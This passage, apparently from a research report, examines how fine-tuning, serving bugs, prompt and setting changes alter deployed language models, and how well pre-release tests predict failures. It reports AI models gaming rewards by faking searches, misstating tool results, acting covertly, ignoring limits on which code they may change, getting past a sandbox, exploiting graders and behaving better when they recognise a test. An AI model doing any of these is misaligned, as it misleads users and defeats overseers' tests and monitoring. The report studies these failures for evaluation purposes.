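Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment comes from training for too long. They saved copies of each model during fine-tuning, then looked for the last copy that was not significantly more misaligned than a model trained on secure code. In the runs where misalignment appeared, these copies had already learned 93% of the task on average. They couldn't save copies of GPT-4o, so they reduced its learning rate, which controls the size of each training update, to 0.03 times the usual value. This removed about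 three-quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly 98% of the task performance.

Betley and colleagues, however, doubt that stopping early is enough. When they followed a Qwen model with 32 billion weights through training, its performance on the task kept improving after misalignment had appeared. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules and found no strong run that learned the narrow task just as well while staying better aligned. Even in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, the early copy of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one under adversarial prompts. Early stopping seems worth trying because it takes little effort, but the deployer still has to test the resulting model.

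The risk of broad misalignment looks small for a company with good training data. Domingues and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts as the harmful datasets but with good answers, and these models barely shifted. Betley and colleagues cite a study in which at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before broad misalignment appeared. The risk is more realistic for a company that trains on old support transcripts full of wrong advice. In experiments, training on incorrect answers written by people has also caused broad misalignment, although the models often became incoherent too, which should make the problem easier to notice.

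Companies that sell fine-tuning can screen customers' data, which should catch openly harmful examples. Screening would have more trouble with the ten obedience examples that Qi and colleagues wrote, since they contained nothing toxic. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 generated sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed any that contained numbers with negative associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still cause misalignment. No reviewer could have spotted the problem by reading the numbers, so a provider also has to test the fine-tuned model.

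### Three faults in serving Claude

A model can also get worse when nobody has changed its prompt or weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how this happened to Claude between August and early September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs, and sells access directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. Users began reporting worse answers in early August, and engineers eventually found three overlapping bugs.

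| Fault | Models affected | Began | Fix or rollback began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 September |
| A TPU misconfiguration gave high probability to tokens that should be rare | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September |
| A compiler bug corrupted the choice of likely tokens | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September |

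The routing fault first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the Claude Code users active during the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Routing was "sticky", so once a user's first request went to the wrong server, their follow-ups were likely to go there too.

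The second fault was easier to see. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, or a programmer might get code with an obvious syntax error.

The third fault began with rounding. Claude calculates the probabilities of possible next tokens in a 16-bit number format, but the TPU's vector processor works natively in 32 bits. The compiler, which translates the model's code into instructions for the chip, could therefore run some steps at 32 bits to save time. Suppose, to simplify, that the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.4010 and 0.4005. In the 16-bit format, numbers of this size are about 0.002 apart, so both round to 0.4004. If one step records the maximum as 0.4010 and the next searches the rounded values for a token at least that likely, it finds none, and the most likely token is dropped.

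In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and added a workaround. In August 2025, it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a separate bug in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the chip processes together). The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic replaced the fast method with an exact one that was slightly less efficient.

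### Why the tests missed the bugs

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, makes spot checks, and releases changes to a small group of users first. It says its evaluations missed the decline in Claude's responses partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding agent that writes a stray Thai character may see the resulting error and correct it, and so pass a test that checks only the final program.

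Averages probably hid the routing fault too. Even if every misrouted request had failed, a fault affecting 0.8% of requests could have lowered the overall pass rate by at most 0.8 percentage points. A user stuck on the wrong server would have had a much worse experience than the average suggested.

Users' reports were more sensitive than the tests but harder to interpret, because each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms and some users noticed nothing wrong. Anthropic's privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's routine server change. It has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the production systems, where routing errors like this one can appear.

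Anthropic describes the harm as lower quality and reports no effect on refusals. In principle, though, a fault that drops the most likely token could also drop the first word of a refusal, and the model would continue from whatever replaced it. Safety tests run on a correctly working server would not reveal this problem.

A deployer that runs an open model can also reduce its numerical precision, storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. At 16 bits, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, compared with 35 at 4 bits. But 4 bits can represent only 16 values, so compression rounds each weight to the nearest one, and many small shifts could change close decisions such as whether to refuse a borderline request. Anthropic's incident doesn't indicate how large that effect is, because its bug came from a mismatch between two precisions, not from compressed weights. A deployer therefore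 can't assume that the developer's published results apply to a compressed copy.

### Settings, memory and search results

The prompt line about length was one of three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026. Another came on 4 March, when Anthropic reduced the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had made the model slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. Users complained, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. The tests seem to have measured the trade-off reasonably well, but Anthropic misjudged whether users would prefer speed or intelligence.

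The other change affected the agent's memory of its own work. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can later see why it made each edit. On 26 March, Anthropic began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The software should have done this only once, but a bug caused it to clear the reasoning again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

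The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that someone had left and resumed, which short tests rarely include. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning also hid it in most sessions. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

Some outside evidence suggests that the agent's behaviour changed. According to InfoQ (2026), Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first, and that its reasoning had become measurably shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her claims, but it describes many of the same symptoms.

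Anthropic says the API was unaffected throughout this period. A customer who tested the same models through the API could have found nothing wrong while Claude Code users were getting worse results.

The evidence on memory that lasts across conversations is thinner, and comes mostly from the cases of worsened sycophancy that OpenAI noticed in ChatGPT.

Retrieved documents can change a model's answers within days, as happened with Grok 4 soon after its launch in July 2025. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the model had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web. It found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" and gave that as its answer. Another version of Grok had produced the material, which reached Grok 4 through web search, without any training. A test run a week earlier could not have found this failure, because the meme did not yet exist.

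When asked for its opinion on a topic, Grok 4 searched for what Musk or xAI had said about it so that its answer would match theirs. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI responded by changing the system prompt. That fix does not carry over to products that use other system prompts.

A developer can also replace the model behind a product without changing the rest of it, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. Lyu and colleagues describe a "change nothing, change everything" effect, which is good evidence that such updates disrupt agents but doesn't show how often.

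### A result belongs to a configuration

These cases support testing the combination of model and software that customers will use, and recording exactly what it contained. Meng likewise defines a deployed agent as the set of its models, policy layer, templates, routing and version number. If any of these changes, the earlier test result applies to a different system.

Testing every combination is rarely practical. A product that runs on three kinds of hardware, with two types of server, three effort settings and four customer prompts, already has

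3 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 72 configurations,

before anyone updates the model. Deployers have to choose which changes justify retesting, and the size of an edit is a poor guide. The length limit in Claude Code and the three lines in Grok's prompt were all short pieces of text, but the first cost 3% on one coding test and the others helped produce praise for Hitler.

Some changes are minor. Fine-tuning on good answers caused almost no broad misalignment in the controlled comparisons, though a deployer should still check refusals afterwards. The routing fault that reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour affected fewer than one request in 250,000 on Google's cloud platform. Anthropic's switch to the exact method of choosing tokens may slightly change which unlikely tokens the model considers, and the company expects customers to benefit from adjusting their settings only in rare cases.

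## Do test results before release predict behaviour in use?

Even when a developer tests the same configuration that customers will use, the failure rate in testing can be hundreds of times higher than in use, because the test prompts differ from the ones customers send. OpenAI has published the most detailed attempt to fix this, a method called deployment simulation, in which a new model answers real past conversations before release. Its forecasts usually got the direction of large changes in failure rates right, but overall they were no more accurate than assuming the new model would fail as often as the old one.

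### Why a hard test gives the wrong rate

Suppose we sort a product's conversations into kinds. The failure rate that customers experience is

w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ,

where w is the share of conversations of each kind and f is how often the model fails on that kind. A test can measure the f values well and still give the wrong total, because its author chose the shares.

Suppose 0.1% of an assistant's conversations are deliberate provocations. The model fails on 20% of those and on 0.01% of ordinary conversations, so its overall failure rate is about 0.03%. A test made up only of provocations would give a failure rate of 20%. Now suppose an update halves failures on provocations to 10% but triples failures on ordinary conversations to 0.03%. The failure rate on the test would fall from 20% to 10%, while the rate in use would rise from about 0.03% to 0.04%.

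Developers test with hard prompts because easy ones stop showing any difference between models. OpenAI builds its "challenging prompts" from real conversations that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 gave unsafe answers to 17.8% of the challenging prompts about harassment, and estimates that about 0.056% of its replies in ordinary ChatGPT conversations would violate the harassment policy, a rate some 300 times lower. OpenAI warns that results on the challenging prompts do not represent average traffic.

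A test set built from old failures also covers new ones poorly. If an update makes a model fail on requests that earlier versions handled well, the set is unlikely to include those requests.

Models with comparable benchmark scores can also differ by a factor of about ten in expected failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found this by sampling 9,000 responses from each model on the same 90 prompts, then multiplying each failure rate by a volume of use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the specific settings of the test.

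### How deployment simulation works

Deployment simulation takes the shares from real traffic instead of from a test author. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to the sampled message and delete everything after it.
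2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list and fix the instructions for a grader (here, a model that labels replies) for each kind. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare.

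If a past ChatGPT user asked for help with a refund letter and then objected to the draft, the candidate model would be given the request, the old model's draft and the objection. It would generate only the next reply, as though it had written the draft itself.

This is an approximation, since a different model might have written a draft that the user accepted. The researchers report that, in early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their estimates. Even so, failures that build up over a conversation seem harder to forecast this way, because the old model wrote all the earlier replies.

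The fifth step makes a safety test a prediction that can turn out wrong, but the same graders label the replies before and after release. If a grader can't recognise a failure, it will be missing from both counts, and the forecast will look accurate.

### What OpenAI tested

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with personal identifiers removed. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all using the versions that reason before answering. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and nine mostly concerned honesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sycophancy was not a separate category, but two categories were similar to it: encouraging emotional dependence and reinforcing delusions.

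The researchers already had the outcomes for the earlier models when they made their forecasts. GPT-5.4 was the stricter test because nobody on the team looked at its outcomes until 21 April 2026, after all the forecasts were registered. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March, before release, then improved its simulation and registered new ones on 20 April, so some of the final forecasts came after release.

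The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One assumes that each failure will be as common in the new model as in the last one. The other estimates failure rates from scores on the challenging prompts, which exist for nine of the disallowed-content categories. To convert scores into rates, the team fitted a line for each category through the results of only three earlier models, so this second method was probably easy to outperform.

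### What the forecasts got right

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Among categories that had challenging prompts and whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) using the challenging prompts. Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of large changes.

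The gap between 92% and 54% depends partly on one category, extremism, which accounts for three of the challenging prompts' six misses. No model gave an unsafe answer to the extremism prompts, so the results couldn't be used to predict which model was worse, and it is fair to count those cases as misses. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 of 10 and the prompts score 7 of 10, which is better than a coin toss.

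Neither method was much use for predicting changes smaller than 1.5-fold. The paper reports that the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 8 of 14 changes, and the challenging prompts 9 of 14.

The forecast rates were also in roughly the right range. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5, measured as a ratio, so a forecast of 10 and a real rate of 15, or the reverse, would give that error. Across 60 pairs of forecast and real rates, the correlation on a log scale was 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

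That correlation is limited evidence of forecasting skill, because some failures are over a hundred times as common as others, and any method that identifies the common ones will correlate well with the real rates. On the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the forecasts correlate with the real rates at about 0.88, and GPT-5.2's old rates correlate with them at about 0.87.

The simulation was clearly more accurate than the challenging prompts in some individual categories. For example, GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the challenging prompts about non-violent crime, so the fitted line predicted 0.7 violations per 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4.

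### No overall gain over last time's rates

This table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
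| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts its own reasoning contradicts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, false claims about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%, which is the kind of warning a developer would want. But it missed a large rise in encouraging emotional dependence, one of the more worrying failures in the list.

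To compare whole sets of forecasts, the researchers used a score that measures how surprising the outcome was under each forecast. If a forecast gives a failure probability p, and K of N replies fail, the score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] ÷ N.

Lower scores are better, and a confident forecast of a very low rate gets a heavy penalty if failures turn out to be common. The simulation scored better than the old rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. There was no evidence that it was better overall (p = 0.66).

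A few categories largely decide that average. Compared with last time's rates, the simulation did worst on facts that the model's reasoning contradicted and on calculator hacking, and best on false claims about tools. If we leave out the contradicted facts, the simulation does better overall. Simulation may still be useful, but OpenAI has not yet shown that it is a better guide than last time's rates.

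The researchers point out that GPT-5.4 resembled GPT-5.2 in many categories, which made the old rates hard to improve on as predictions. The simulation was closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by at least 1.5 times, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. This is a reasonable defence, since large changes matter most. But a developer preparing a release doesn't yet know which categories will change, so it can't use the simulation only where it works best.

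The evidence against the challenging prompts is also weaker than it first looked. In the blind April forecasts, the simulation predicted rates more accurately than the challenging prompts did (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found and corrected an error that had made the challenging prompts look worse, and p rose to 0.047. They say this final result should not count as confirmatory. The March forecasts were the only ones made before release, and they did not convincingly beat the challenging prompts either (p = 0.13).

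### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. A user who asks what five nights at a hotel would cost might see what looks like a search and assume ChatGPT checked the current price, when it only multiplied a number it already had. The total may be correct, but the apparent search makes it seem better supported than it is.

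OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means earning a high training score by an unintended route. Presumably, training gave some credit for using the search tool, and the model learned to earn that credit without searching. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1 and was that model's most common misaligned behaviour in the study. The new model produced it in reply to ordinary requests, so the earlier conversations did not need to contain it.

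The researchers ran their automated audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1's release and concluded that it would have revealed calculator hacking in advance. They know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT during the period, and the audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misalignment. This is encouraging, but it is only one success, made in hindsight, with a fairly common failure. The method also can't be expected to find very rare failures, because they may not appear in the sample.

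The simulation for GPT-5.4 tested for the right problem but greatly underestimated how often it would occur. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. A developer comparing the forecast with GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved, but the rate roughly tripled.

### Where the errors come from

A forecast can go wrong because users' conversations change after release, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. The researchers separated the two by running GPT-5.4 on two sets of past conversations, one from GPT-5.2's period and one from its own. The overall error is then

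real rate ÷ forecast = (real rate ÷ rate on its own conversations) × (rate on its own conversations ÷ forecast).

The first ratio on the right compares the real product with a simulation that uses the same kind of conversations, so it isolates faults in the simulated environment. The second compares results in the same environment when only the conversations differ. If one ratio is above 1 and the other is below 1, the two errors partly cancel, so a forecast can be right by luck.

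The worst forecasts were wrong mostly because of the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must have accounted for at least an eightfold error on calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's own, a problem they say they have since fixed. Calculator hacking was probably affected most because it consists entirely of how the model uses a tool.

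If the simulated environment did cause the largest errors, they are an engineering problem, which should be easier to fix than unpredictable changes in users' behaviour. But a developer could have identified the affected forecasts before release only by testing the simulation on a model already in use.

OpenAI now makes that check, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that when the company simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations, the median error was a factor of only 1.2. Because the conversations were the same, this error measures how faithful the simulation is, not how accurate a forecast for a new model will be.

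In the same document, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5, except that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40% and disallowed responses on mental health would fall by about 40%. OpenAI compared simulated rates for the two models, instead of comparing simulated rates with real ones, to avoid errors common to both simulations. That is sensible, but the company tested many categories at a lenient significance threshold without correcting for the number of tests, so either predicted change could be noise.

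OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. In April it forecast about 56 harassment violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5. In July it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but found no significant difference in harassment between the two models. Most of the apparent drop probably comes from changes in the method, so comparisons of rates from different system cards are unreliable.

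Even a perfect simulation could not match a single true failure rate, because the rate changes while a model is in use. In the median category, the rate varied more during the weeks one model was in use than it differed between that model and the next. This may be partly because OpenAI changed the system prompt and other settings during those weeks. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period to get broad coverage, but now think that using only the most recent ones might work better.

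### Simulating an agent's tools

A developer can simulate a chat reply from text alone, but an agent's next step depends on what its tools return. The developer can't run an unreleased agent on the real systems, because it might cause the harm the test is meant to predict, and usually can't rebuild those systems exactly as they were.

Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the agent's tools. If the agent asks to open a file, the second model supplies simulated contents. The team used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with the coding agent Codex, and had GPT-5.5 continue sessions that GPT-5.4 had begun.

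To make the simulator's answers realistic, the researchers gave it

- the original session, so that an identical tool call could get an identical result, including any failures;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which it could actually run commands;
- a searchable database of past tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

A judge based on GPT-5.4 then had to tell a real continuation from a simulated one. The judge chose the simulation as the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra resources and 49.5% of the time with all of them, where guessing would give 50%.

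This result is impressive for such a difficult setting, but the judge and the simulator used the same underlying model, and a better judge might detect differences that this one missed. Realistic sessions can also still give the wrong failure rate. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, though, they got rates similar to the real ones. They also forecast that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the paper omits the most important check, which is how GPT-5.5 then behaved in internal use.

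In the simulations, GPT-5.5 was more likely than GPT-5.4 to treat existing work as its own, to ignore limits on which code it could change, and to act when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of the misalignment was of low severity.

The simulator has less recorded data to draw on when a new agent takes actions that the old agent did not. The long-running OpenAI model described above got past a sandbox barrier that had stopped earlier models. Recorded sessions with those models would have contained few tool results from beyond the barrier, so a simulator would have had to invent most of what the new model found there.

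OpenAI now says that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can also reveal to a model that its environment is artificial and influence its behaviour. One commenter in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* says that tool errors, or files that have changed since the model last read them, make models suspect they are being tested even in real use.

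OpenAI still relies on the method for its strongest models. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks produced about half as many high-severity flags for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could well behave better, but some of the difference might come from misbehaviour that the graders raising these flags now miss. Many of them depend on reading the model's reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

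### Can outsiders run the same test?

No independent team appears to have replicated the study, and none could do so fully, because the conversations are private. Williams and colleagues chose WildChat as a public substitute, the collection of real chatbot conversations that Anthropic also used to test its filters. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

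The team had three newer models write the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when using OpenAI's own recent data. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would show a given failure less often were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough for a rough ranking of risks, but not for a close decision between two models.

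Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning, which the graders use to judge honesty. When the researchers hid the reasoning, the average error on the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The error can rise more for individual failures. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study of five models, found that hiding the reasoning roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

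WildChat revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to the real rate, but it was generally poor at predicting failures connected with agents. In six categories of such failures, including false claims about tools and about finished work, Sheahan and Carroll found prediction errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. About two-thirds of the conversations they sampled have no more than two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting, so an outsider testing a coding agent would learn little from them.

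*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses 5,851 coding-agent sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection, and has GPT-5.6 Sol label the main failure in each. These sessions look much closer to an agent's real work, but someone with access to production data would have to check whether they predict real failure rates, as OpenAI did for WildChat.

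A public collection also lets researchers compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes conversations. For those 11, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97.

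This could mean that behaviour in everyday chats predicts behaviour when the stakes are high. Or it could mean that Petri's overall score mostly reflects everyday faults, such as poor instruction-following, in which case the agreement provides little evidence about serious misconduct. The researchers don't know which is right. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. Using a different judge hardly changed the ranking, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

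### Products that the forecasts leave out

The ChatGPT forecasts don't cover most of the business products discussed here. Williams and colleagues excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex from that part of the study, along with temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. An airline that uses a model through the API has its own system prompt, tools and customers, so a rate measured in consumer ChatGPT may be too high or too low for it.

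The airline could run a simulation itself if it has kept its logs and has permission to use them. Before switching models, it would have the new model answer a sample of past customers' messages, using tools that can't issue real refunds. It would then grade the replies against its own policies. It would have far fewer conversations than OpenAI, so it could forecast common failures much better than uncommon ones.

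Past conversations are also a poor guide to behaviour when the product changes. When OpenAI's personal agents became able to pay for purchases, earlier chats could not have shown how often the agents would buy the wrong thing. Williams and colleagues caution that their results come from a series of fairly similar models and don't show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

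A new product has no past conversations. The airline could replay transcripts from its human support staff, but customers may write differently to a chatbot, and the transcripts would not contain the agent's tool calls. The airline could also invent conversations and choose which situations they cover, but it would again be guessing how common each situation is.

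## Do models behave differently when they recognise a test?

All the tests described so far rely on a model behaving as it would in ordinary work. But some models behave better when they recognise a test and others behave worse, so a developer can't assume that the real failure rate is higher than the measured one.

### Three things to measure

Researchers call a model's recognition of a test "evaluation awareness" and measure it in two main ways. One is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. The other is to read the model's reasoning while it works on a task and count how often it mentions a test unprompted.

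A broader measure counts metagaming, which is any reasoning about how someone grades or oversees the model. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes a model told not to write code for a calculation. The model considered whether anyone could check, concluded that its tool calls would be visible, and decided to obey. It didn't need to decide whether it was in a test, because the same reasoning would apply to a customer's monitoring software. Metagaming can also be mistaken, as when a model recognises a safety test but wrongly concludes that it will score well by following every instruction.

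Williams and colleagues took all three measurements on GPT-5.2 in their work on deployment simulation. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 read and labelled the transcripts.

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Reasoning contains metagaming | 61.9–76.0% | 0.12% |

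The last two rows cover only alignment tests, which check for misconduct such as deception or reward hacking. On tests of skill, such as maths exams, GPT-5.2 never mentioned an alignment test. Its metagaming rate on these tests was as low as 0.84%, which is still seven times the rate in real conversations.

The near-perfect scores in the first row partly reflect how obvious the tests were. The copies that labelled transcripts relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. They mislabelled real conversations mostly when users were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments. They also read complete transcripts, whereas a model in the middle of a task can judge only from what it has seen so far.

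Models could already recognise tests fairly well in 2025. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study of nine models and 1,000 transcripts, in which random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination would score 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents. All the models guessed "test" too often.

### How recognition distorts a failure rate

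Recognising a test does no harm unless it changes what the model does. Suppose a model takes a share a of cases to be tests. It fails on a fraction f₁ of those and a fraction f₀ of the others. If test cases and real cases are otherwise alike, then

measured rate − real rate = (a in the test − a in real use) × (f₁ − f₀).

For example, a model might recognise 80% of test cases and mistake 10% of real ones for tests. If it fails on 2% of the cases it takes for tests and 10% of the rest, its failure rate is 3.6% in the test and 9.2% in use. If it instead fails on 10% of the cases it takes for tests and 2% of the rest, its failure rate is 8.4% in the test and 2.8% in use.

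The error is zero if either bracket is zero. More realistic tests shrink the first bracket, because the model then suspects a test about as often as it does in real use. The second bracket is zero if the model behaves the same way whatever it suspects, which is what developers want from alignment training. Researchers disagree mostly about the sign and size of the second bracket, and both seem to vary between models and tests.

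### Models that behave better when they suspect a test

The best-known evidence is an experiment that OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published in September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the researchers wanted to reduce scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They thought current models could not yet carry out full schemes, so they counted "covert actions" instead, such as lying, withholding information, and deliberately breaking rules or underperforming.

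Researchers trained two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about and follow a written specification that ruled out covert actions. They then tested both models in more than 180 environments, which went well beyond the situations used in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

But the training also made the models' reasoning mention testing more explicitly. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed the recognition of a test from the reasoning and decreased when they added it. Some of the improvement could therefore come from better recognition of tests, so 0.4% is a poor estimate of how often o3 would act covertly in a product. Covert actions also became more common again after the researchers gave a model further training aimed only at performance.

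Anthropic found a similar effect by changing a model's internal activity instead of its written reasoning. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that the company identified features (patterns of internal activity) that had become stronger in Claude Sonnet 4.5 during alignment training, several of which tracked fake or suspicious content. When Anthropic suppressed some of these features, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. This supports the Apollo result, but a feature for suspicious content may have other useful functions, so suppressing it could make behaviour worse for reasons unrelated to testing.

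A small experiment on a newer model suggests that recognising a test now has a larger effect on behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a "honeypot", a task that contains a tempting but forbidden shortcut, and added one line to the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1 barely changed, going from 57% to 53%.

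On a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. But when an ordinary programming task happened to have exploitable flaws, Fable 5.2 exploited them. After a couple of days' work, peralice tentatively thinks that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does and has mainly become better behaved in recognisable honeypots. One ordinary task is weak evidence for this, but it is a reason for caution about Anthropic's own tests with bait outside a sandbox. In those tests, misuse fell sharply in the newest models, while Mythos 5.2 voiced more suspicion that it was being tested.

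### Agents that did worse in the test

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite in all six models they studied at OpenAI. They looked at how agents respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. For example, an agent clearing out old files might find a request not to delete a folder because its backup has failed.

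Researchers compared models' results on a test of respecting warnings with real decisions, taken from anonymised Codex logs, that depended on a similar distinction. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test than in real use. The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

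Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that the matching is approximate and that six models are too few for firm conclusions. The matching matters because if the test's warnings were easier to overlook than those in the Codex logs, or its tasks gave agents a stronger reason to continue, the models would have done worse in the test even if they had never suspected they were being tested.

The agents' success rate was closely related to what they thought the test was about. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when their reasoning correctly identified the aim as respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when it identified the aim as resisting prompt injection. The overall rate was 46.1%.

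This pattern makes sense for an agent trying to pass the test. If it expects a prompt-injection test, it could mistake the note about the failed backup for the attack, ignore it, and delete the folder in the belief that this is safe.

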